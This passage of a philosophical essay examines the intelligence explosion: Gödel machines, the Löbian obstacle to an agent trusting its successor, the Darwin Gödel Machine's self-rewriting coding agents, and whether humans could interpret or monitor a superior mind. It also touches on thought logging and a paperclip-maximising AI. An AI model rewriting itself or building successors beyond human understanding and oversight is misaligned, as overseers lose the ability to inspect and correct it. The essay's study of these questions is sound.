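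Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think that an AI far above us in some ways and below us in others is much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task. Such an AI could be very dangerous or very useful without meeting the usual definition of superintelligence. People waiting for a human-like machine to appear first might not recognize it.

A strange mind is not necessarily different in kind in Shanahan's sense. A pocket calculator works unlike a brain, but a faster and more reliable human could match it at arithmetic. How strange the first machines in the series are would depend on how human-level AI is built. If it came from brain emulation, they would think as people do, and strange minds would appear only if a later generation departed from that pattern. If it comes from machine learning, the first machines may already think unlike people, and making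 them faster and larger would not make their thinking human.

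## Can a designer build a mind it does not understand?

If the first machines in an intelligence explosion already think unlike people, the engineers who build them may not know how they think. Igor Aleksander, one of the sceptical AI researchers in the symposium, thought this ignorance would prevent anyone from building them. According to Chalmers, Aleksander argued that nobody can design a system of greater than human intelligence without complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology.

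The objection fits a familiar picture of engineering, in which someone who wants to strengthen a bridge first works out what holds it up. Chalmers replies that people could emulate a brain with little theory of how it thinks, then work out the theory by experimenting on the emulation. He adds that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one, so their users would not need a complete theory of the human mind.

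Emulation answers only part of the objection, because Aleksander meant intelligence above the human level, which a faithful copy of a brain would not reach. The reply therefore depends mainly on evolution and learning. Natural selection produced the human brain, and even if that took a lot of luck, it shows that a process can produce a mind without anyone understanding how that mind works.

### What designers specify and what training finds

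A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers choose how the weights combine to turn an input into an output. They also choose the training examples, a measure of error called the loss, and a rule for changing the weights to reduce the loss. They do not choose the final weights. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − *η* × slope

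where the slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and *η* (eta) sets the size of the step.

Take a network with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input by *w*. The designer wants an output of 6 when the input is 2, and sets the loss at (2*w* − 6)². The slope of the loss is 8*w* − 24. If *w* starts at 1 and *η* is 0.1, the slope is −16 and the first step takes *w* to 2.6. The next two steps take it to 2.92 and 2.984, and *w* keeps approaching 3. The rule uses only the slope at each point, so it works without any account of why 3 is the right answer.

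Anyone can see in advance what training will produce when a model has only one weight. A large language model has billions, and training adjusts them to predict the next piece of text. Some passages are easier to predict for a network that can add, or that can keep track of which character in a story knows a secret. Training therefore tends to favour weights that do these things, although no programmer wrote instructions for them. The designers can read every weight in the finished network, but they can't tell from the numbers alone which weights do the adding. Researchers have to study the network to find out.

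Designers decide even less in artificial evolution. They specify how programs vary from one generation to the next and the test that determines which ones survive, but they need not know in which direction any program should change. Similarly, dog breeders produced excellent sheepdogs for centuries by breeding the dogs that herded best, without knowing how a dog's brain controls herding.

A weaker form of Aleksander's objection still holds, because breeders do have to recognize a good herder. Training and selection work only if there is some way to tell better results from worse ones. In chess the rules determine who has won, so a program can learn to play far better than its designers. Anyone training a superhuman philosopher would have to judge the answers without knowing which were right. A test can also miss something important, as when a dog that wins every herding trial turns out to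 bite children. A cautious designer might therefore want better evidence than a test score, especially before letting a machine rewrite itself.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the strictest possible standard of evidence. His machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works as follows:

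1. The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver that acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs.
2. The program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the costs of computing, the environment as far as the programmers know it, and the program's own initial code. Another axiom gives a utility function, *u*, which measures expected future success.
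3. The proof searcher tries out many short programs that generate proofs. These programs can also propose a rewrite of the machine.
4. The searcher looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem: *u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(carry on as before).
5. When it finds one, the machine checks that there is still time to switch at the moment the theorem specifies, and then runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace everything in the program, including the proof searcher.

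Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine whose initial problem solver needs a very long set-up phase before it does anything useful. If every press of a lever brings a reward, the machine may find a short proof that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. It only has to work out which choice will bring more reward, not how much each will bring.

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search and might later find a better rewrite. A proof of the target theorem accounts for every such rewrite, so it shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, so it can't get stuck with a change that is better only than similar alternatives. This optimality is relative to the utility function and the axioms, and the conclusion holds only if the axioms are consistent.

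The machine has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will also fail to find proofs of many provable ones. Schmidhuber is not troubled by the unprovable cases, because he thinks humans could not do much about them either. But engineers routinely improve programs without a proof, by trying a change and keeping it if it helps.

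Even short proofs could take far too long to find. The initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of its time equal to that program's assumed probability. If there are ten possible instructions and the program it needs is 20 instructions long, the probability is 1 in 10²⁰, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's guarantee that the initial search is efficient ignores such constant factors. The machine could in principle replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof that the replacement was worthwhile.

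### Trusting a successor that reasons

A Gödel machine can work out what will happen if it starts pressing a lever, but for the reasons Vinge gave, it can't work out every decision of a successor more intelligent than itself. It therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor. The obvious one is that the successor will also act only on what it has proved. In 2013, the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this reasoning runs into a problem when the successor uses the same proof system as the machine.

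*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simple agent to explain the problem. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an intelligent component that it doesn't fully trust. This component may suggest another action if it supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The proof must be in a fixed formal theory *T*, such as the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). The agent checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if it is valid.

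People who believe that *T* proves only truths can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default. Now suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same design and the same theory. It would like to approve the successor by the argument that people used to approve the agent itself:

1. The successor departs from its default only when *T* proves that another action is at least as good.
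2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is where the trust fails, because the agent has to prove it inside *T*, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. In words, if *T* can prove that a statement would be true if *T* proved it, then *T* can already prove the statement. Writing ⊢ for "proves" and □φ for "φ is provable in *T*", the theorem is

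if *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ.

To trust its successor, the agent needs □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "this action is at least as good as the default". By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove all these statements, and so prove that no available action is worse than the default, whatever the default is. If the agent trusted *T* about all statements, φ could also be "0 = 1", and *T* would prove a contradiction. This special case is Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

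So an agent that uses ZFC cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. In a later paper, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they called the general problem of trusting a more intelligent successor "Vingean reflection".

The obstacle also prevents a mistake. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. If it trusts its future self completely, it can reason that tomorrow it will either press the button or have proof that the button will get pressed later, so it need not act today. It reasons the same way every day, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, so it presses the button now. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid this "procrastination paradox".

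Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle too. Schmidhuber says a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects. That may be true of any proof the machine finds, but the machine may be unable to find one if the rewrite's benefit depends on the successor's own proofs. The lever example avoids this difficulty because a program that only presses a lever doesn't prove anything.

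### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution gives each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be ZFC plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can trust a successor that uses *T*₆, but after seven rewrites it has reached *T*₀ and can't justify another in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. A finite number of levels might be enough for a finite explosion, since an agent that started at *T*₄₉ could approve the 49 generations in Chalmers's example. But a machine that kept improving itself would probably make many small changes in each generation, and each would use up a level.

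Fallenstein found a better method, an infinite sequence of theories in which each can prove that the next is reliable for a limited class of statements. These are statements that something holds at every moment, where a computer can check each moment separately, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can use the sequence to justify any number of rewrites, but only if its environment is computable and it can express its goals as statements of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares still considered the problem open.

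Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the aim as building successors that trust as much mathematics as the original did. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities. Because avoiding that obstacle isn't enough for trust, they also sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their own properties in later versions.

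Another option, which *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests, is to forbid a machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. The machine could then improve the rest without having to justify a new reasoner, but the fixed parts might hold back all its descendants.

The difficulty extends beyond machines that prove theorems in set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and it offers two alternatives that avoid this. Fallenstein and Soares accept that a realistic agent would not reason about the world entirely in formal logic, but they expect similar problems in other designs. So far, the people who build self-improving systems have mostly avoided the obstacle by not requiring proofs.

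### Testing instead of proving

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent a new tool may help one model and confuse another.

The agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and organizes its work. The agent rewrites this code but doesn't change the model. Every agent that still works goes into an archive, from which the system repeatedly picks a parent. Agents that score well and have few offspring are more likely to be picked, but even poor scorers have some chance. The parent studies the records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent first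 on ten coding problems, then on more if it looks promising.

After 80 rounds the best agents were much better than the first one. The tests were SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software, and Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also moved the best agents to different models and to the test they had not evolved on:

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
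|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements were sensible and easy to describe. Agents learned to view a file by line instead of all at once, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have another model choose the best one. The gains on unfamiliar models and tests suggest that the agents had not simply adapted to one benchmark, although the last gain in the table is small.

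The comparison most relevant to the proportionality thesis is with a version in which the first agent made all the changes. Its early gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving, so better agents seem to have been better at producing agents. The archive also helped, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents.

These results are far from an intelligence explosion. The language model supplied most of the agent's intelligence and never changed, so the gains resemble those of a programmer who gets better tools and work habits but keeps the same brain. Humans also designed the procedure for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it. Some of the measured gain was luck, since the best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used to select it but 30.7% on the full set. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and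 nobody knows whether a longer one would have produced further gains.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores better at coding is better at modifying itself. This is plausible, because self-modification is a coding task, but the Polyglot experiment tests it only loosely, since o3-mini took the tests while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, addresses the gap between the two abilities by guiding its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to what Chalmers's argument requires. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that later systems, including one called Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that modifies them.

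*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a compromise between proof and ordinary testing. Its method accepts a change only with a statistical certificate that keeps the risk of error within a fixed limit. The base model is again frozen, so the method can only select among behaviours the model already produces.

People can read the changes the Darwin Gödel Machine makes to its own code, and the archive shows which agent produced each new one. They know much less about the language model that wrote the changes. Zhang and colleagues want future versions to retrain that model, and they warn that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". A record of changes would be much less helpful if each change were billions of new weights.

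### Successors that their makers do not understand

An AI+ that trained its successor would be in much the same position as today's engineers. It would be more intelligent than they are, but the mind it had to understand would also be more complicated. Yampolskiy's argument from the number of states a mind can have applies equally to a machine and a much larger successor. Even if the machine could find a proof that its successor would do better, the proof might not help it understand the successor. It could check a billion lines of proof and still have no idea how the successor thinks.

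An AI+ that cared about its goals might refuse to create a successor it could not vouch for, which could stop an intelligence explosion. Chalmers would count this refusal as a motivational defeater. But if several such machines existed, one that was satisfied with good test results could continue the explosion.

It is also possible that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out the complete psychology that Aleksander demanded, and then design its successor deliberately instead of training it. The argument for an explosion does not require this, because each machine only has to produce a better one. If no machine understood the one it made, humans would be the first in a series of makers that did not understand what they had made.

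## Could there be a mind we cannot interpret at all?

Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion suggests that there could be a mind we cannot interpret. Shanahan expects a greater-than-human AI (AI+) to be far harder to understand than the lion, because it might share even less of our form of life. He asks whether we can say anything about such an AI without our own values and concepts distorting it. Popular stories usually portray machines as either devoted to human welfare or ruthlessly selfish, and he regards both as stereotypes drawn from modern Western society.

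A talking lion would be easier to understand than the remark suggests. Lions get hungry, feel the heat and protect their young, as people do. If a lion made one sound whenever zebras came near and another whenever it wanted shade, a patient listener could start to work out what the sounds meant. A lion that nobody could understand would have to make sounds with no such connection to its life, and it is hard to say why those sounds would still count as talking. The philosopher Donald Davidson turned this difficulty into a general argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974).

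### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson argued against the idea that different groups of people might have entirely different systems of concepts, so that what is real for one group is not real for another. He noticed that people who argue for this idea describe the supposedly alien concepts in their own language. For instance, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language expresses a worldview too different from ours to be matched with English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

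Davidson links concepts to languages. If people can translate two languages into each other, their speakers share a conceptual scheme. A completely alien scheme would therefore need a language of which we could translate no significant part. One quick objection is that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson agrees with the conclusion, but he thinks that simply asserting it would make translatability part of the definition of language. His full argument runs as follows:

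1. To recognize a language without translating any of it, we need some other mark of a language. The usual proposals are that a language organizes the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
2. Organizing requires several things to organize. Nobody can organize a closet without arranging the shoes and shirts inside it. If an alien language sorts things differently from ours, it has to pick out many of the same things, and then we can translate a good deal of it.
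3. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
4. We have no understanding of truth, as applied to a language, that is independent of translation.
5. So we can't make sense of a scheme that is true but untranslatable.

The fourth step relies on a requirement set by the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for German has to imply, for every German sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of each statement translates the German sentence, so nobody could supply it for any sentence of an untranslatable language.

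This is the argument's weakest step. Tarski's condition is a test for theories of truth, and Davidson accepts that it does not define truth. Someone who knows no Japanese can also meaningfully say that most sentences in a Japanese encyclopedia are true. Davidson could reply that we understand this claim because we know other people can translate Japanese. The disagreement is then about whether "true" would keep its meaning for sentences that nobody could ever translate.

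Davidson also considers an attempt to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. An intelligence explosion might produce a series like this if each machine could explain its successor to its predecessor but every explanation lost something. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian and not doing something else. If they told us they were, we might wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

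Good evidence could remove that doubt. Suppose the Saturnians repeatedly told us that, according to the Plutonians, a comet would appear on a certain night, and each time it did. We would then have reason to believe that the Plutonians had a language and that many of their statements were true. But our evidence would be Plutonian statements about comets that had reached us in English. The example therefore supports belief in a language that we can translate only in small part, a more modest claim than the one Davidson attacked.

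### Why interpretation starts from agreement

Davidson argues separately about languages that we can translate only in part. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. If a ketch sails past and a friend says "Look at that handsome yawl", he may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We decide what he means by considering what he could reasonably believe.

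We know neither what a complete stranger's words mean nor what she believes, and we need to know each to work out the other. Davidson thinks we can begin only by assuming that she agrees with us about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If she accepts a sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, we take it to mean that it is raining. If we allowed that she might be wrong about nearly everything, the sentence could just as well mean that it is snowing, and nothing she did would count against this. The principle leaves room for mistakes and disagreements, but we can identify them only if we share many other beliefs with her.

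Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone had radically different concepts or beliefs from our own. He doesn't infer that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

The principle of charity is harder to apply to a superior mind. A superintelligence would presumably reject many of our opinions because they were wrong, and an interpreter who assumed it shared them would misread it on those subjects. This would be no problem when it talked about the weather but might be a serious one when it talked about physics. The interpreter could use what they agreed on to learn from the superintelligence, as a student learns from a teacher, but she might not be able to follow it very far.

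Davidson says he will ignore possible asymmetries in translation, but we should expect one with a mind superior to ours. A machine trained on human writing might be able to translate everything people say, while people could translate only some of what it thought. Its fluent English would be good evidence that it used a language, but would not show that all its thinking could be put into English.

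### Bats and nine-year-olds

The best-known argument that there are facts humans can't conceive is in Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". A bat finds its way by sonar, and Nagel argues that people cannot imagine what this is like for the bat. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) quotes Nagel's conclusion that some facts cannot be stated in any human language.

But a bat is easy to interpret in other ways. Anyone who watches it swerve around a branch and catch a moth can tell what it was after and what it detected. So even if Nagel is right about its experience, the bat is not an example of a mind we can't interpret at all.

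Nagel replied directly to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes the view Nagel opposed, that whatever exists must be something that beings with minds like ours could conceive of. Nagel thought that Davidson's claim about truth and translation committed Davidson to this view. A person who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it now but could learn to, so snow is consistent with the view. Only something that required a dramatically better mind to conceive of it would be a counterexample.

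To show that the view is wrong, Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could never understand some truths that we understand. We can also imagine beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs, and such beings might understand truths that we never could. In AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand*, a reader objects that nine-year-olds are very clever, and that they may fail to understand Maxwell's equations only because they lack time and information. This is a fair objection to an example about ordinary children, but Nagel's version works only if the limit is permanent and comes from their minds rather than from a lack of schooling.

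Edward finds Nagel's reply unconvincing because it never addresses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. He thinks Nagel explains only why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding, and compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people naturally believe in free will.

The permanent nine-year-olds in Nagel's example could apply Davidson's argument to adult physics. They would say that they can't translate the physicists' sentences and can't understand truth apart from translation, so it makes no sense to suppose that these sentences express truths beyond them. Their conclusion would be false, so Davidson's reasoning is unreliable in our case too, even if nobody can say which step is wrong.

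However, the nine-year-olds have the same sort of bodies as adults, live in the same places and speak the same language for most purposes. They can follow nearly all everyday adult conversation and fail only with advanced subjects such as physics. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally like this, and says that we can make sense of such failures because translation succeeds elsewhere. Nagel's example therefore counts against the claim that we could grasp every truth that anyone can state, but not against Davidson's claim about languages that we can't translate at all.

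A closer analogy would be nine-year-olds who couldn't interpret anything that adults said or did. They would have no reason to believe that adults had minds, even though adults do. Nagel would take this to show that reality can go beyond anything people could have grounds to believe in. Davidson would say the story makes sense only because we tell it from the adults' side. Borgoni and Pedroso, in *Is Nagel Davidsonible?*, trace the dispute to Nagel's picture of a single world that is free of points of view but can be reached from many. Davidson rejects this picture because he thinks it depends on separating concepts from the neutral material they apply to.

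Edward also argues that Davidson could accept that there are truths we can't understand. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and asks why a player has just resigned. The players show on the board how the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow. Further tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler positions. The child already has all the concepts used in the explanation, such as a king and a move, so the difficulty isn't a missing concept.

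A superintelligence might likewise describe its plans in plain English and still no one could follow them. Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it guarantees only that people could translate the plans. Plans that we could translate but not follow are a real possibility for the kind of mind that Shanahan's test excludes, since we might be unable to follow a plan with too many interacting parts even if a larger human mind could.

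### The void of inscrutability

Davidson's argument is about language and belief. Shanahan makes a similar argument about consciousness, using a diagram in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025). One axis measures how human-like an entity is, and the other its capacity for consciousness. A brick is in the bottom left corner, with very little of either. The region where the capacity for consciousness is high but human-likeness is very low contains no entities, and Shanahan calls it the void of inscrutability. In the 2024 paper, the void is larger and includes any capacity for consciousness above zero.

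Shanahan asks where to place an entity whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society, but which nobody can make sense of. Nobody can even think of a way to share a world with it. He argues that our concept of consciousness can't be applied to such an entity, and that if it belongs in the diagram at all, it belongs beside the brick. He therefore rejects what many people would say, which is that the entity might be conscious in some unimaginable way or might not be conscious at all, and that we could never find out which.

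Shanahan's reasons come from Wittgenstein's remarks on private language. People learn to use a word like "pain" in shared situations. For example, they see someone touch a hot pan and pull back, and they respond with sympathy. A word that stood for something purely private would have no use, because nobody else could tell whether the speaker was using it correctly. According to Shanahan, talk of consciousness begins in our life together in a shared world, and we extend it to other creatures when we see them act with a purpose. The important question about a strange entity is therefore whether people could "engineer an encounter" with it, at least in principle.

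People need only diving equipment to encounter an octopus. In 2022 the UK Parliament recognized octopuses as sentient, after a scientific report found with high confidence that they met seven of eight criteria. Shanahan points out that attitudes to octopuses changed because of what people learned about their behaviour and nervous systems, which nobody had to share an octopus's experience to learn.

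His more exotic example is a featureless white cube that explorers find on the Moon. The cube does nothing except give off a distinctive pattern of heat. Scientists discover that the activity inside it is a form of computation. After much study they find that one part of this computation simulates a world of objects, while another part controls one of the objects. Engineers then add an object to the simulated world and use it to interact with the agent inside. This puts people in the same position towards the agent as towards an octopus, though it doesn't establish that the agent is conscious.

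The cube example also raises a problem for Shanahan's view. If the scientists had given up too soon, they might have classed the cube with the brick, even though an encounter was possible all along. He holds that there are no hidden facts about consciousness, but the possibility of an encounter can itself be hidden. So people could never be sure that an entity was inscrutable and didn't just need more study.

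A realist like Nagel would object that Shanahan confuses what we can say with what exists. As Thomas explains Nagel's realism, the limits of what we can know give us no reason to think reality is limited in the same way. On this view, the inscrutable entity either suffers or doesn't, whether or not anyone can describe its suffering. This matters in practice because people who see a creature as conscious usually feel they should treat it decently. If the realist is right, treating an inscrutable entity like a brick could be cruel.

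Shanahan would reply that the realist imagines consciousness as a private thing hidden inside the entity, a picture that Wittgenstein meant his remarks to remove. He claims that talk of consciousness has no use here, either to affirm it or to deny it, so he is not claiming to know that the entity has no inner life. Placing the entity beside the brick obscures this, because that position means having little or no capacity for consciousness. Leaving the entity out of the diagram would be clearer. Shanahan himself calls the diagram philosophically problematic and says its purpose is purely rhetorical.

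Shanahan's claim that the void is empty also depends on how he defines his terms. In the 2024 paper, an entity has the capacity for consciousness to the extent that our vocabulary for consciousness applies to it. If this vocabulary doesn't apply to inscrutable entities, they lack that capacity by definition. This will not persuade someone who uses "conscious" to mean that there is something it is like to be the entity. But that person has to explain what the word means if nothing could ever count as evidence that it applies. Shanahan's argument is more convincing as a claim about what people could have grounds to say, and Davidson's claim about alien beliefs went no further than that.

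An existing system can also be easy to talk to and still give us no clear way to apply the word "conscious". By Davidson's standard, a chatbot's English is about as interpretable as speech can be. But Shanahan places simple chatbots at the edge of the void, because they have no body in a world we share, so nobody can engineer an encounter with them. He thinks that putting a language model in a robot, or in an avatar that people can meet in a simulated world, would at least make the question of its consciousness meaningful.

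### The intentional stance

Dennett proposed a weaker test for having a mind, which requires neither a language nor a shared form of life. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards a system by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it probably wants, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail.

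The test is easy to pass at the lowest level. Shanahan gives the example of saying that a thermostat thinks it's too cold, which is harmless because nobody expects to have a conversation with a thermostat. The stance becomes useful when a system can pursue the same aim in many different ways, because we can then use the aim to predict what the system will do when circumstances change.

The stance also shows that a mind can have very strange values and still be interpretable. In an example of Bostrom's that Shanahan discusses, a superintelligent AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. This aim is much further from human life than anything a lion wants, but anyone can see why the AI would want more metal and factories.

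Shanahan gives reasons to expect a superior mind to be open to this kind of interpretation. Any being that investigates the world rationally has to distinguish how things seem from how they are, so it needs something like beliefs that it can correct. He also suggests that creative intelligence may depend on applying a huge number of parallel processes to a single problem, and that anything organized in this way has a unity of purpose. This is only a conjecture, and he says it leaves room for beings unimaginably different from us, but if it is right, even those beings would have aims.

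A mind would completely resist the intentional stance only if no set of beliefs and aims predicted its behaviour better than a physical description of its parts. The predictions must be of new behaviour, because we can always invent aims to fit what a system has already done. We could say that a rock wants to stay where it is, but this adds nothing to what we can predict from physics. By Dennett's standard, if attributing beliefs and aims to a system didn't improve our predictions, we would have no reason to call it a mind, however complicated it was.

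People might also fail to find a pattern of beliefs and aims that was really there. Dennett thinks such patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, so by his standard a system could have a mind even if no human could interpret it. Another machine might be able to interpret it. The idea of a mind that humans could not interpret therefore makes more sense than the idea of a mind that nothing could interpret.

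In his 2010 paper, Chalmers assumes that AI systems will have goals, desires and preferences, but he admits that AI+ and AI++ systems might be too foreign for this description to be useful. His argument that intelligence would rise doesn't need the assumption, because that argument depends on what machines can create. But if the ideas of goals and interests didn't apply to AI+, it would be hard to say what his motivational obstacles were.

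### Reading beliefs from the inside

Davidson's interpreter works from what a speaker accepts as true and the circumstances in which she accepts it. Engineers have more evidence about an AI system because they can also record everything that happens inside it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should use this evidence to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. He challenges them to build a tool for "thought logging", which would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. It might record, for example, that the system believes a bridge is closed and wants to reach the other side of the river.

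Researchers already have some methods that could contribute to such a log. One is probing, which trains a simple program to detect from a network's internal activity whether the network represents a particular fact. But researchers have to choose the fact in advance, so a probe can't find an idea that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders separate a network's activity into simpler features without researchers having to choose them beforehand, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents. Even a correct label such as "bridge" doesn't reveal whether the system believes that the bridge is closed, fears that it is, or is only considering the possibility.

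A thought log would also have to be in a language people can read. If a machine used a concept that no human language could express, researchers might be able to identify the activity involved and measure its effect on the machine's decisions, but not write down what the machine believed.

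## Are there ideas that human minds cannot grasp?

If people could never express a concept, they might also be unable to form it. This inability is called cognitive closure. A dog, for example, cannot understand what a mortgage is. Philosophers who argued that humans also cannot grasp some ideas were mostly thinking about consciousness and the limits of science, not machines.

### The case for closure

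The most general argument that such ideas exist comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Fodor held that every finite mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent. Humans are finite, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness and dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. His argument doesn't depend on evolution, so it applies equally to a superintelligence, which would also be unable to think some thoughts.

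But a fixed structure doesn't necessarily rule out much. A typewriter with a few dozen keys can produce any book in English, though a piano cannot play the notes between its keys. To show that the human mind is more like the piano, Fodor would have to point to something specific about how the mind works.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which are unsolved questions that humans could solve in principle, from mysteries, which humans could never solve. He thinks we do science with a particular set of mental capacities, a "science-forming faculty", which has limits like any other biological organ. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds an evolutionary reason for these limits. Brains use a lot of energy, and our ancestors could survive without being able to understand the whole universe, so natural selection did not favor that ability.

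People who think some ideas are beyond human minds usually argue by comparison with other animals. No amount of training will teach a pig the rules of chess or what a prime number is. Humans are animals too, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were able to understand everything there is to understand.

This comparison makes it likely that we have some limits, but it gives little evidence of where they are. Our ancestors had no more use for prime numbers and electrons than pigs do, yet we understand both. One possible reason, suggested by Penn and colleagues' work on animal minds, is that humans can combine symbols freely and other animals cannot. If that ability lets us understand nearly everything, the limits of pigs are a poor guide to ours. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that a world in which intelligence evolves must be intelligible. But our ancestors had to understand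 only the parts of the world that affected their survival, so his argument gives no reason to expect that we can understand the rest.

Colin McGinn developed the idea of closure in the most detail. He defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find three conditions in his view. First, the obstacle has to lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because it results from where we are and would affect any observer here. Second, the obstacle has to hold in principle, so a lack of time or money doesn't count. Third, it has to be complete, so that the mind could never produce a true theory of the thing.

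McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks there is an entirely natural explanation that humans can never reach. He conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which they combine. For example, we can explain why water is liquid by describing how its molecules slide past one another. No description of how neurons combine seems to explain in the same way why a burn hurts. McGinn says much the same about free will, the self and meaning.

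McGinn's conjecture might explain why these problems have lasted so long, but there are other possible explanations. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that a question can go unanswered because it is badly put, like the question of how an eternal soul gets into a body. Shanahan agrees with McGinn that our failure to settle the mind–body problem reflects a limit of the human mind, but he attributes it to an ingrained habit of thought, not to missing concepts.

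### Understanding the question

Dennett objected that a monkey is a misleading model for our situation. A monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, so electrons don't puzzle it. But people puzzled by free will understand the question well enough to argue about it for years.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett added an argument about language. Fodor and Chomsky both emphasize that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Of all the possible books made of short, grammatical English sentences, one must contain the best statement in English of the solution to the problem of free will. If we could understand each of its sentences, it is hard to see why we couldn't understand the solution.

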